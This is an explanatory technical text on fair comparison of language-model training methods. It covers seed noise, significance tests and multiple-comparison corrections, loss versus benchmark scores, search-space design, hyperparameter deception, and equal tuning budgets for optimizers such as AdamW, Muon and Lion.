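Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer modifications. For each modification, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens with the same recipe and scored it by its average on 12 benchmarks. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, so there are 19.

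Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, with a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. Zhao and colleagues ran most modifications only once. They computed a z-score for each modification by subtracting the baseline mean from its score and dividing by 0.208, and they treated z-scores above 2 or below -2 as significant. Six modifications were significantly better than the baseline, six were significantly worse, and seven were within the noise.

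Only two of the six improvers survived the Bonferroni correction. Both change standard parts of the Transformer:

- Softpick changes attention, the mechanism that decides how much weight each earlier token gets. It sets every weight below the average to zero. It scored 49.22, a z of 4.47.
- HybridNorm moves one of the steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. It scored 48.96, a z of 3.19.

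Zhao and colleagues then trained a selection of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500, when values in the network grew uncontrollably. They attribute this to a known instability of its design in deep networks. They did not tune any method separately, so a different training recipe might have prevented the failures.

Seven of the modifications that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters finished training at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. This is weaker evidence than seven independent comparisons would be, because all seven use the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are too large. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth.

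### Retesting the two winners

The z-scores treat 0.208 as the exact noise, but it comes from three runs. They also ignore the error in the baseline's mean. For a single new run with score x, a test that allows for both uses

t = (x − b̄) / (s_b √(1 + 1/n_b))

with n_b − 1 degrees of freedom. For HybridNorm this gives 3.19/√(4/3), or 2.76, and with two degrees of freedom p is about 0.11. The result is not significant even before any correction.

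Zhao and colleagues also ran two more seeds of Softpick, which allows a Welch test of three runs against three. The table compares the possible tests.

| Test | Softpick: p | Softpick: p × 19 | HybridNorm: p | HybridNorm: p × 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, one run, noise treated as exact | 0.000008 | 0.00015 | 0.0014 | 0.027 |
| t-test, one run against three baseline runs | 0.06 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
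| Welch test, three runs against three | 0.0053 | 0.10 | no extra runs | no extra runs |
| t-test with pooled noise of three methods | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.25 |

The last row pools the noise of the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm (another modification with three seeds). It uses all three Softpick runs and the single HybridNorm run. HybridNorm fails every test except the first. Whether Softpick passes after correction depends on whether pooling is justified.

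The fresh seeds are better evidence, because Softpick's first run won the comparison and its score may therefore include some luck. The two later runs scored 49.05 and 49.31, and their average of 49.18 is almost the same as the first run's score. A t-test of these two runs against the three baseline runs gives a p of about 0.017. Zhao and colleagues ran extra seeds only for Softpick and QK-Norm, so the correction is for two tests instead of 19, and the result still passes. Softpick's gain of about 0.9 points is therefore probably real for this model and recipe. HybridNorm's gain of 0.7 points remains unproven, and testing it would require new seeds at 1.2 billion parameters.

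More baseline runs would have made every comparison more sensitive. With three baseline runs, a single run of a new method must lie about 22 standard deviations from the baseline's mean to pass the corrected t-test. HyperConnections, a modification that scored 9.8 standard deviations below the baseline, would therefore not count as significantly worse. With ten baseline runs, the threshold drops to about 4.3 standard deviations. The seven extra runs, each about 16 hours on an eight-chip machine, would have used little compute compared with the rest of the study.

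Zhao and colleagues state in their methods section that each seed changes both the starting parameters and the data order, but they state in an appendix that the data order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the noise floor may be slightly higher than 0.208 points, though probably not by much, because the starting parameters alone usually produce most of the noise.

### When loss and benchmark scores disagree

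Since loss is less noisy than benchmarks, it is tempting to rank methods on loss alone. The Tencent results show how this can fail.

| Method | Validation loss | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8 |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2 |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3 |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1 |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2 |

Sigmoid Attention and SSMax replace softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. Their losses are only 2 to 3 per cent above the baseline's, but their benchmark averages are 16 and 6 points lower. AttnRes, which changes how information passes between layers, has almost the same benchmark average as SSMax but a much higher loss.

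Zhao and colleagues suggest that Sigmoid Attention can't concentrate on a single earlier word. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which often depends on finding one word in the passage, fell from 42 per cent to almost zero. Predicting ordinary text needs this skill less often, so the average loss hardly changes. But their breakdown by task doesn't account for the whole drop in the average score. They report drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other eleven tasks, which would lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16. Either the breakdown contains an error or something else contributed to the drop.

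Earlier evidence that loss and benchmarks agree came mostly from comparing settings within one architecture. Agreement is less certain when the architecture or the training text changes. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a baseline trained on 240 billion tokens predicted held-out text better than a model trained on 160 billion tokens with web addresses, yet both scored 56.7 on benchmarks. Allen-Zhu adds that some alternatives to the Transformer reach a low loss early by memorising quickly but do badly at complex reasoning.

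Validation loss is noisy too. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on a different brand of chip, its validation loss changed by 0.015. QK-Norm beat the baseline by only 0.012, so the small loss advantages in the table may also be noise. The benchmark average changed by only 0.01 points between the two chips, but BoolQ rose by 2.9 points and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by 2.1.

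A practical approach is to report both loss and benchmark scores, each with its own noise floor. Loss can detect small differences between recipes for the same architecture. Evaluating a new architecture also requires benchmark scores, averaged over many tasks because single tasks are too noisy.

### A small gain with ten seeds

Researchers can prove small gains when runs take little compute. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In May 2026, the blogger djdumpling and two classmates at Yale set a record by shortening the training schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410. To make up for the lost steps, they added a correction that removes the part of each attention output that repeats what the token already carries. The strength of the correction is adjustable for each attention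 head.

They trained each version with ten seeds on a similar machine with H200 chips. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Version | Steps | Time (seconds) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record code | 1,440 | 80.40 ± 0.11 | 3.2794 ± 0.0015 |
| Old code, shorter schedule | 1,410 | 78.76 ± 0.05 | 3.2832 ± 0.0009 |
| New method | 1,410 | 79.85 ± 0.21 | 3.2787 ± 0.0011 |

The middle row is a control that cuts 30 steps without using the new method. This saves more time, but the loss misses the target. At the same 1,410 steps, the new method lowers the loss by 0.0045 (Welch test, t of about 10). It also takes 0.55 seconds, or 0.7 per cent, less than the old record code (t of about 7.6).

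The write-up reports a Welch p-value of about 0.0014 for the loss difference between the new method and the old code at 1,440 steps. But the published figures give a difference of 0.0008, a t of only about 1.3, and a p of about 0.2, so the two versions reach about the same loss. The value of 0.0014 matches the test required for a record, which is whether the new method's ten runs average below 3.28.

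The team had tried about two dozen ideas, so the p-value needs a correction. Multiplying 0.0014 by 24 gives about 0.03, still below 0.05. They then trained the method 11 more times on an H100 machine, and the loss averaged 3.2789, again below the target, with a p-value of about 0.006. The team hadn't used these runs to choose the method, so the runs independently confirm the result.

### Faults that every seed repeats

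Extra seeds can't reveal a fault in the baseline that affects every run in the same way, just as they can't correct for under-tuning.

In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied methods that keep the rows of a model's weight matrices at right angles to each other. In their own experiments, on models of 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, they found no reliable benefit over a simpler rule that controls each row separately. They then re-examined five methods with published gains and traced each gain to another cause.

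One of the five was POET, whose published code stored its AdamW baseline's parameters in a 16-bit format. With 32-bit storage, AdamW's loss improved by 0.08 to 0.15, at least twenty times the noise that Sengupta measured in a small model. POET's advantage in short runs shrank from 0.031 to 0.009, and in longer runs AdamW did better.

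## Deciding which settings each model may tune

Before any runs start, researchers comparing two methods have to decide which settings the methods will share and which to tune separately for each. They can use one recipe for both or search for a separate recipe for each, and this choice can change which method performs better.

### One recipe or two

A shared-recipe comparison needs little compute, because each method takes only one run plus repeats with new seeds. It also isolates a single change, so if two models differ only in their normalisation layers, any gap between their scores comes from those layers or from noise. The Tencent study of 19 Transformer modifications used this design, and a separate search for each modification would have multiplied the compute required.

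The drawback is that somebody tuned the shared recipe for a particular method, often one of the two in the comparison. Weight decay shows how badly a shared value can fit. Lion, an optimizer that came out of an automated search over update rules, looks only at the direction of each gradient average:

new θ = (1 − ηλ) θ − η sign(u)

Here u mixes the running average of gradients with the newest gradient. Lion uses only the sign of u, so every parameter moves up or down by exactly the learning rate η. AdamW moves each parameter by η m/√v, which is usually less than η because gradients of opposite sign cancel in m but their squares don't cancel in v. Lion therefore takes larger steps at the same learning rate and needs a lower rate to compensate. But each step also shrinks the parameters by a fraction ηλ, so lowering η weakens the weight decay unless λ rises. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization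 Algorithms* (2023), which introduced Lion, advises a smaller η and a larger λ than for AdamW.

Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. If Lion's learning rate is a sixth of AdamW's, these values shrink the parameters equally at each step. Sharing one weight decay would give Lion a sixth of its best value at 0.1, or AdamW six times its best value at 0.6. For Kron, another optimizer, the best value was about 0.5, which Wen and colleagues consider crucial to its lead over AdamW. A study that fixed weight decay at the conventional 0.1 could easily have reported that Kron performs worse than AdamW.

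Supporters of the shared recipe can reply that many developers want a drop-in replacement. These developers have a working recipe and no compute for a new search, so they want to know what happens if they change only one component. A comparison with a shared recipe measures this, provided the recipe is the one they use.

Per-method tuning addresses the other question, which method wins when each runs at its best, and there is some evidence that it gives more reliable answers. Soap's developers were among the few who ran an independent hyperparameter search for their AdamW baseline. They claimed a speedup of 1.4, and of the published claims theirs came closest to what Wen and colleagues later measured. Allen-Zhu trained a standard 8-billion-parameter Transformer at several learning rates, and it scored 2.5 points above the Transformer baseline that Nvidia had reported for the same data and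 training budget. A new architecture that beat Nvidia's baseline by two points would have lost to Allen-Zhu's. (The true gap may be a little smaller, since Allen-Zhu's summary tables give each task's best score across the learning rates, which lets in some luck.)

The main objection to per-method tuning is that its result depends on the search space. A researcher can tune both methods and still favour one by giving it a wider range of values or more settings to vary. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi et al., 2019) suggests that the search space may be the most important single factor behind the optimizer rankings in the literature. However, researchers can publish a search space for readers to check, whereas the bias in a shared recipe stays hidden until somebody retunes the methods.

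Giving both methods the same search space can be unfair because it assumes that settings with the same name should take similar values. For example, a weight-decay range of 0.05 to 0.2 contains AdamW's best value but not Lion's. Choi and colleagues point out that settings with the same name can even have different units, so two search spaces cannot be made equally large. They give each optimizer its own search space.

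A benchmark can instead penalize methods that need tuning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes the self-tuning track of AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, where each algorithm must use one fixed set of hyperparameters on nine deep-learning tasks. An optimizer that is excellent when tuned for each task can lose on this track to one that is good on all nine tasks with the same settings.

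### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

Most comparisons end up between the two extremes, with some settings shared and others tuned separately. Google's tuning guide gives a way to decide which is which. It sorts hyperparameters by the part they play in one particular experiment:

- A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the experiment is meant to measure.
- A nuisance hyperparameter is one that researchers must tune separately for each value of the scientific one, because otherwise the comparison is unfair.
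- A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, and the conclusion may not hold at other values.

The same setting can play any of these roles. The number of layers, for example, is a scientific hyperparameter in a study of depth and a fixed one in a study of optimizers. The table applies the scheme to the question of whether Lion reaches a lower validation loss than AdamW on a 300-million-parameter Transformer trained on 6 billion tokens.

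| Setting | Part it plays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Scientific | The question is about it |
| Learning rate | Nuisance | Lion needs a lower one |
| Weight decay | Nuisance | The best values differ about sixfold |
| Warmup | Nuisance | A poor value can ruin a run |
| β₁ and β₂ | Nuisance, or fixed at each optimizer's own default | The names match but the jobs differ |
| ε | Fixed, AdamW only | Lion has no ε |
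| Batch size | Nuisance if affordable, otherwise fixed | The ranking may depend on it |
| Architecture, data, number of tokens | Fixed | The answer holds for these only |

The guide calls hyperparameters such as β₂ and ε "conditional" because they exist only for some values of the scientific hyperparameter, and it warns against assuming that two conditional hyperparameters are the same just because they share a name. In AdamW, β₂ controls the average of squared gradients. Lion keeps no such average, so its β₂ must do something else.

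With unlimited compute, researchers would tune everything except the scientific setting. In practice, each extra nuisance setting spreads the trials more thinly and raises the risk that one method ends up poorly tuned. Google's tuning guide advises fixing a setting when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than tuning it. Fixing a setting does the most harm when it interacts strongly with the scientific one, so the guide treats learning rate, momentum and the other optimizer settings as nuisance settings by default.

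A difference in batch size may be enough to reverse a ranking of optimizers. In 2025, Semenov and colleagues published an optimizer benchmark much like that of Wen and colleagues. They found that Mars and a similar optimizer, AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found that Muon clearly beat Mars, and they attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never went below 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix work by averaging out gradient noise, and small batches produce more of it. The groups probably chose different batch sizes because of their hardware. Semenov and colleagues worked mostly on one to eight H100 chips, and Wen and colleagues on the equivalent of about twelve, which large batches use more efficiently. If batch size does explain the disagreement, each ranking is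 correct for its own batch sizes but not in general.

### One constant that reverses a conclusion

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed how much the choice of search space can determine a study's conclusion. They started from a well-known 2017 study by Wilson and colleagues, which compared adaptive optimizers, which scale each parameter's step to its own gradient history, with simpler ones that don't. The study trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The adaptive optimizers included Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, and the simpler ones included SGD and heavy ball, which is SGD with a running average of past gradients (momentum).

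Cooper and colleagues first repeated the original search. They tried learning rates spaced by powers of two and left Adam's other settings, including the constant ε, at their defaults. They trained every configuration five times. SGD and heavy ball reached higher test accuracy than Adam, as in the original study.

When Adam's search also included ε and nothing else changed, all the optimizers performed about equally well at their best settings. This result contradicts the conclusion that non-adaptive optimizers beat adaptive ones, which the search without ε had supported.

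The reason lies in Adam's update, η m/(√v + ε). The default ε is 10⁻⁸, but the search used values between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². At that size √v is negligible next to ε, so the step is practically (η/ε) m, which is the heavy-ball step with a learning rate of η/ε. Adam with a very large ε can therefore imitate heavy ball, and Cooper and colleagues were sure before running any experiments that they could make it do at least as well.

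The winning version of Adam hardly adapts, so it is arguably Adam in name only, and the second search doesn't show that adaptive steps help on this task. The general claim about adaptive methods still fails, although the narrower claim that Adam with its default ε does worse than SGD here survives. Cooper and colleagues suggest that restricting the claim to small values of ε might have avoided the problem.

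They use the term hyperparameter deception for the possibility of reaching opposite conclusions from different, equally reasonable searches. Nobody has to intend it. To define it exactly, they borrow the evil demon of the philosopher Descartes and imagine an opponent who may run any searches, choose their ranges and seeds, and delete whatever results are unhelpful. Write Bp for "the researcher concludes p", and ◇ₜ for "an opponent with an expected compute budget of t can bring it about that". A way of drawing conclusions is free of deception at budget t if, for every claim p,

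¬(◇ₜ Bp ∧ ◇ₜ B¬p)

The opponent must not be able to reach both the conclusion that SGD beats Adam and the conclusion that it doesn't. The ordinary grid search on VGG16 fails this test.

A second example involved no unusual settings. Cooper and colleagues trained an LSTM on WikiText-2 with two optimizers, heavy ball and Nesterov momentum, and tuned only the learning rate. Nesterov did better when they tried the values 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but heavy ball did better when they used a coarser grid of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

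### Why a significance test doesn't help

Both these comparisons had repeated runs and error bars, and in the VGG16 case the first, misleading result was statistically significant. A significance test can show whether the same search would give the same answer with different seeds, but not what a different search would have given.

Cooper and colleagues argue that the choice of search space can't be included in the test as another source of randomness, because researchers don't draw their grids at random from any known distribution. For the same reason, they describe the problem with logic instead of statistics.

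### What defended random search guarantees

Their remedy is a stricter way to interpret a random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion from each group as if it were the whole search. The researcher accepts a conclusion only if it is the same for all R groups, and otherwise concludes nothing.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this procedure is free of deception at budget t, under one assumption. The opponent may choose the distribution from which the search draws its settings, but any two permitted distributions must be similar. No region of the search space may be more than e^γ times as likely under one as under the other. It is then enough to have

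R ≥ √(t e^(γK) / K)

with t counted in trials. The proof works because an opponent who wants a false conclusion has to fool every group at once, and the expected cost of doing so grows exponentially with R. The researcher's own cost grows only with the square root of t, which lets a modest search withstand a much richer opponent.

With groups of K = 10 trials and an opponent with t = 10,000 trials, the researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials, if γ is 0.1. If γ is 1, the researcher needs about 4,700 groups, or 47,000 trials, which is more than the opponent has. The protection requires few trials only when the permitted search spaces are nearly the same.

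The guarantee also covers only whether groups reach consistent conclusions, not which method is really better, as Cooper and colleagues state. If every permitted search space leaves out Adam's good values, all the groups can agree on a wrong answer. The theorem also does not cover the jump that reversed the VGG16 result. A search that fixes ε at 10⁻⁸ and a search between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² have no settings in common, so γ is infinite and no number of groups is enough for the guarantee to hold.

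The researcher therefore still has to choose a sensible range first. Cooper and colleagues started with values of Adam's ε between 10⁻¹² and 10¹², moved the range towards the best results, and stopped when Adam began to get worse. They then ran 200 random trials for each of three optimizers. They drew 11 trials at a time, took the majority verdict rather than requiring unanimity, and repeated this 10,000 times. In about 79 per cent of the draws, the verdict was that SGD does not beat Adam. A researcher who requires 75 per cent agreement would accept that conclusion, but one who requires 80 per cent would conclude nothing. The proof doesn't apply to this looser, majority-vote procedure.

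In pretraining, 600 trials are affordable only for small models. The habit of widening a range until results get worse costs far less.

### Search spaces that contain one another

The trick with ε is an example of a relationship that Choi and colleagues had described two years earlier. One optimizer is a special case of another if the second, with suitable settings, can imitate the first one's steps as closely as desired. SGD is momentum with the momentum coefficient set to zero, and Adam with a very large ε approximates momentum. Similarly, SGD is a special case of Nesterov momentum, which is a special case of NAdam, a version of Adam that uses Nesterov momentum.

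When one optimizer is a special case of another, the more general one can't do worse if both run at their best settings, because it can reproduce the other. It was unclear whether this mattered in practice, since those settings might be impossible to find. Choi and colleagues tested this on image and language tasks, giving each optimizer its own search space and 10 to 100 trials, depending on the task. Within the error bars, a more general optimizer never did worse than one of its special cases.

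Choi and colleagues also reproduced two earlier studies that had found the opposite. One was the VGG16 experiment, and the other included a language model trained on *War and Peace*, on which SGD did slightly better than Adam and momentum when only the learning rate varied. When every setting could vary, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD. They therefore propose counting Adam with a default ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers. Under that definition, the earlier studies were right about Adam with a default ε but did not test Adam with a tuned ε.

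This lets readers check a paper's tuning. If a paper reports that an optimizer clearly lost to its own special case, the search over the general optimizer's settings was too narrow or too short. The check doesn't work for Lion and AdamW, because neither contains the other. It also doesn't help with Adam, NAdam and RMSProp (another adaptive optimizer), where Choi and colleagues found no consistent winner.

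The best ε in their experiments ranged over ten orders of magnitude across just four tasks. Wen and colleagues found that ε hardly matters in language-model pretraining, but they varied it only between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰, where it is small enough that AdamW stays fully adaptive. The two findings are compatible because a setting that has no effect in one range can decide the result in another. Large ε values are also less likely to help a Transformer language model, since on that task Adam needed only 60 per cent as many steps as momentum to reach the target loss.

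In research on pre-pretraining (an extra training phase before the ordinary one), the decisive setting lay outside the search space altogether.

### What a strong AdamW baseline should have tuned

AdamW is the baseline in most optimizer studies and the default optimizer in most architecture studies, so its search space deserves the most care. Wen and colleagues varied the following settings for it, listed here very roughly by how much a poor value costs:

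- Peak learning rate, with trials on both sides of the best value.
- Batch size, as far as the hardware allows, with the learning rate and weight decay retuned to match.
- Warmup length.
- Weight decay. Developers usually exempt some groups of parameters, and both sides of a comparison should handle the exemptions on purpose.
- The end of the learning-rate schedule. The best AdamW runs lowered the rate all the way to zero, and Semenov and colleagues agree that it must become small.
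- β₁ and β₂, which were 0.9 and 0.98 in the worked example of Wen and colleagues.
- The threshold for gradient clipping.
- ε.

Some choices need recording even when nobody tunes them. Ranganath asks researchers who compare optimizers to specify the number format, the clipping rules and the exact implementation of the averages m and v. The 16-bit storage that weakened POET's baseline was one such choice, and no search over the settings listed above would have fixed the problem.

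New methods have their own lists of settings to tune. For Muon, Wen and colleagues tuned one learning rate for the embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors, and another for the weight matrices. This improved Muon's results. Semenov and colleagues had used a single rate, which may be another reason Muon did worse in their study.

### Settings that look fixed but are not

Two runs can also differ in things that their researchers believe they have held constant. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. It reports experiments by an autonomous AI research system that trained small language models on at most ten million words. One experiment tested whether removing some position-related terms from the attention mechanism changed how much a model gains from compact restatements of its training text, compared with plain repetition.

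Although both architectures started from the same random seed, 53 of the 140 tensors (blocks of parameters) they shared began with different values. Each program drew its starting values from a single stream of pseudo-random numbers, and the two programs built their models in different orders.

The architecture initially appeared to change the benefit of the restatements by −0.69. When the system copied the shared parameters from one model to the other, the estimate became +0.07, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The apparent interaction had come from the starting values. The model without the position terms still scored lower overall.

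Using the same seed does not guarantee the same starting weights when the architecture changes. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the names, shapes and starting values of the models' tensors, then copying the tensors that the models share. Tensors with different shapes cannot be copied, so researchers have to average over several seeds instead. They also need to check the data order if the program that shuffles the text draws from the same stream of random numbers as the initialization.

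### Writing the search space down

Researchers can settle most of these questions in a short document before the first run.

1. State the question in one sentence, with the scientific hyperparameter, its possible values, the model size and the number of training tokens. Say whether the claim is about a drop-in replacement or about each method at its best.
2. List every setting that either method has, including those that only one of them has, and mark each as scientific, nuisance or fixed.
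3. For each fixed setting, record the value, where it came from, and what the conclusion will not cover as a result. If the value came from work on one of the two methods, consider tuning it.
4. For each nuisance setting, give the lowest value, the highest value and the spacing, separately for each method. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), a study of a matrix-based optimizer, reports its sweeps this way. It doubles the learning rate between neighbouring values, does the same for 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂, and multiplies ε by ten.
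5. If one method is a special case of the other, make sure that the general method's range includes the settings that imitate it.
6. Fix a rule for extending a range. *Clarifying Shampoo* widens each one until the loss rises on both sides of the best value. The same rule has to apply to the baseline. If the best trials sit right next to a region where runs blow up, Google's guide suggests looking for a stability problem, because the model may be unable to use the higher learning rates it needs.
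7. Say how the comparison will handle choices that don't fit a numerical range. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) doesn't search over the optimizer for its extra phase. In some settings it runs the whole search once with Muon and once with AdamW and reports the better result. It also lists which settings each side may tune. The ordinary two-phase recipe has eight, four of them for the extra phase, and the simpler unified recipe has four.
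8. Check that the parts held constant really match, including starting values, data order and number format.
9. Save the document with a date, and log every later change with its reason. Choi and colleagues chose some of their first search spaces badly and had to replace them, and they published the discarded ones along with the final ones.

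## Setting and spending an equal tuning budget

The search space determines which values a researcher may try for each method, and the tuning budget determines how many. An equal budget can mean equal trials, compute, wall-clock time or number of settings searched, and equalising one of these usually makes another unequal.

### What to make equal

Trials are the easiest unit to count, but a given number of trials goes further when a method has few settings. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, AlgoPerf's developers ran 100 trials for each of four optimizers on the benchmark's nine tasks:

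- NAdamW is AdamW with Nesterov momentum.
- Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update about equally large in every direction.
- AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW.
- DiLoCo alternates stretches of AdamW steps with a single momentum step.

They scored a trial on each task by dividing the time limit by the time the run needed to reach a target, so a run that reached the target exactly at the limit scored 1. They extrapolated the time for runs that missed the target, and a run that would have needed more than twice the limit scored zero. The table gives averages over the nine tasks.

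| Optimizer | Settings searched | Trials scoring 0.2 or less | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Five random trials of AdEMAMix would all score 0.2 or less about 44 per cent of the time. For NAdamW the figure is 17 per cent, and for DiLoCo it is practically zero. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the best expected score. NAdamW and Muon overtook it as the budget grew, and with 100 trials and separate settings for each task Muon was well ahead. Two studies could therefore each give every method the same number of trials and still name different winners. (The failure rates also depend on how wide a range of values the developers drew from, so they don't describe the optimizers alone.)

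Researchers could instead tune the same number of settings for every method, for example only the learning rate and weight decay. This removes the penalty on complicated methods, but it leaves their other settings at guessed values.

Compute is a better unit when one method's steps take longer than another's. If a new method's steps take 25 per cent longer, it gets 80 trials for every 100 of the baseline's. But compute and clock time both depend on the quality of the code. AlgoPerf's 2026 leaderboard has two Muon entries, scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means the fastest on every task. The entry written in the JAX framework repeated Muon's matrix calculations on all four GPUs and scored 0.285, while the one written in PyTorch divided the calculations among the GPUs and scored 0.423. When the developers changed one thing at a time, the hyperparameters accounted for 0.109 of the 0.138 difference,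 or nearly four fifths, the division of work for 0.017 and the framework for 0.012.

Wen and colleagues compare optimizers by the number of training tokens, so that differences in code efficiency do not affect the results. They reason that a good implementation of a matrix-based optimizer such as Muon adds less than 10 per cent overhead per step.

A researcher can also stretch a budget by shortening each trial, but this is risky because the best settings change with the length of training. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 124-million-parameter model for between 1 billion and 16.8 billion tokens. AdamW did better with a weight decay of 0.5 than with 0.1 at every length except the longest, where 0.1 was better, so short trials would have picked the worse setting for the longest run. Stopping long trials early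 is also risky, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross while the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues therefore advise judging only the final checkpoint.

All these units are stand-ins for the real aim, which is that the two methods' shortfalls cancel.

### Tuning that happened before the budget

AdamW and its predecessor Adam have been the standard optimizers for about a decade, and thousands of researchers have tuned them. Someone who starts from β₁ = 0.9, a weight decay of 0.1 and 2,000 steps of warmup benefits from that work. A new optimizer comes only with the settings suggested in one paper. If both then get 20 trials, AdamW's trials refine a recipe that is already good, while the new optimizer's trials must first find the right region. Giving both the same number of new trials therefore favours AdamW, because it has had more tuning in total.

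However, the inherited values came from other people's data, model sizes and hardware, so they can also put the old method at a disadvantage, as GPT-3's learning rate did for the AdamW baselines in several optimizer papers. Similarly, many large-model recipes set AdamW's β₂ to 0.95, but Semenov and colleagues got a lower loss with 0.999 when they retuned for 16.8 billion tokens.

Researchers also inherit hyperparameter values from shared code without noticing. The developers of Soap, a matrix-based optimizer, had compared it with AdamW using settings from popular training code: a very small weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to 10 per cent of its peak, and z-loss, an extra penalty on the model's raw outputs. On a 583-million-parameter model, AdamW beat Soap after Semenov and colleagues raised the weight decay to 0.1, lowered the final learning rate to 1 per cent of the peak and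 removed the penalty.

The opposite worry is that an inventor may tune a new method for months while watching the results, then run the baseline only once at the end. According to Wen and colleagues, the first version of the Mars paper reported that a learning rate of 0.003 improved AdamW significantly, but measured its claimed twofold speedup against a baseline with a much lower rate. The team behind the Kimi models reported a twofold speedup for Muon, while the original speedrun had found a 1.3-fold speedup. The Kimi team's AdamW baseline used learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009, and Wen and colleagues found that AdamW can do better with higher ones.

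The second-place entry on AlgoPerf's 2026 leaderboard, nominally AdEMAMix, shows how well an inventor's tuning can score without the new method. Its configuration phased in the second gradient average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the second average hardly ever took effect. In practice the entry was a well-tuned AdamW, and it scored 0.519. A version that used the second average on every task scored 0.246 and came twelfth.

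No tuning budget can fully correct for earlier tuning, because nobody recorded how much was done. Researchers can at least start each method from its best published recipe, rather than from a shared default, and cite the source.

### A protocol for eleven optimizers

Wen and colleagues set a good example by tuning every method with the same procedure and stopping rule instead of the same number of trials. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on Llama-style models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, with training lengths of one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla optimum.

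1. For each optimizer, they listed the values to try for every setting. AdamW had eight settings.
2. They started from a configuration close to the one in the paper that introduced the optimizer.
3. They searched one setting at a time, accepting only cuts in loss of more than 0.003, until a full pass brought no further gain.
4. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length: all three sizes at one times the optimum, and the smallest model at two, four and eight times.
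5. They worked out which settings needed retuning when the size or length changed.
6. They retuned only those settings for the other six combinations, the two larger models at two, four and eight times the optimum.

Step 5 reduces the tuning the protocol requires. For each of the six combinations, Wen and colleagues collected every configuration they had tried whose loss was within 0.0064 of the best. If the same value of a setting appears in at least one of these good configurations for every combination, the setting can keep that value without retuning. Otherwise, the setting is scaling-sensitive.

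For example, for AdamW on the smallest model in the shortest runs, the best configuration has a loss of 3.529, so the cut-off is 3.535. All values of ε from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ pass, with losses of 3.531 or less. A learning rate of 0.008 also passes, but 0.004 (3.550) and 0.016 (3.538) don't. The learning rate therefore counts as scaling-sensitive if a different value is best for larger models or longer runs.

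AdamW had four scaling-sensitive settings: learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size. Soap had three, and Muon and Kron had only the learning rate. In step 6, the search therefore covered four settings for AdamW and one for Muon. Giving both the same number of trials would have left AdamW with too few or wasted most of Muon's.

Like any one-at-a-time search, the protocol can miss a pair of changes that would help together. Its threshold of 0.003 is also about the size of the seed noise that Sengupta measured in a small model (0.0036), so some accepted changes may have been lucky runs. This should affect all eleven optimizers about equally, but it adds noise to the ranking. The result also depends on the lists of values, which Wen and colleagues chose themselves. They published the code, the runs and the loss for every value they tried around each best configuration, so readers can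 check whether a best value lies at the end of its list.

### From a loss gap to a speedup

To express a result as a speedup, Wen and colleagues fit a curve to AdamW's loss for each model size:

L(D) = α D^(−B) + β

D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are constants from the fit. If a rival reaches loss L, AdamW would need

D_AdamW = (α / (L − β))^(1/B)

tokens to match it, and the speedup is D_AdamW divided by the number the rival used.

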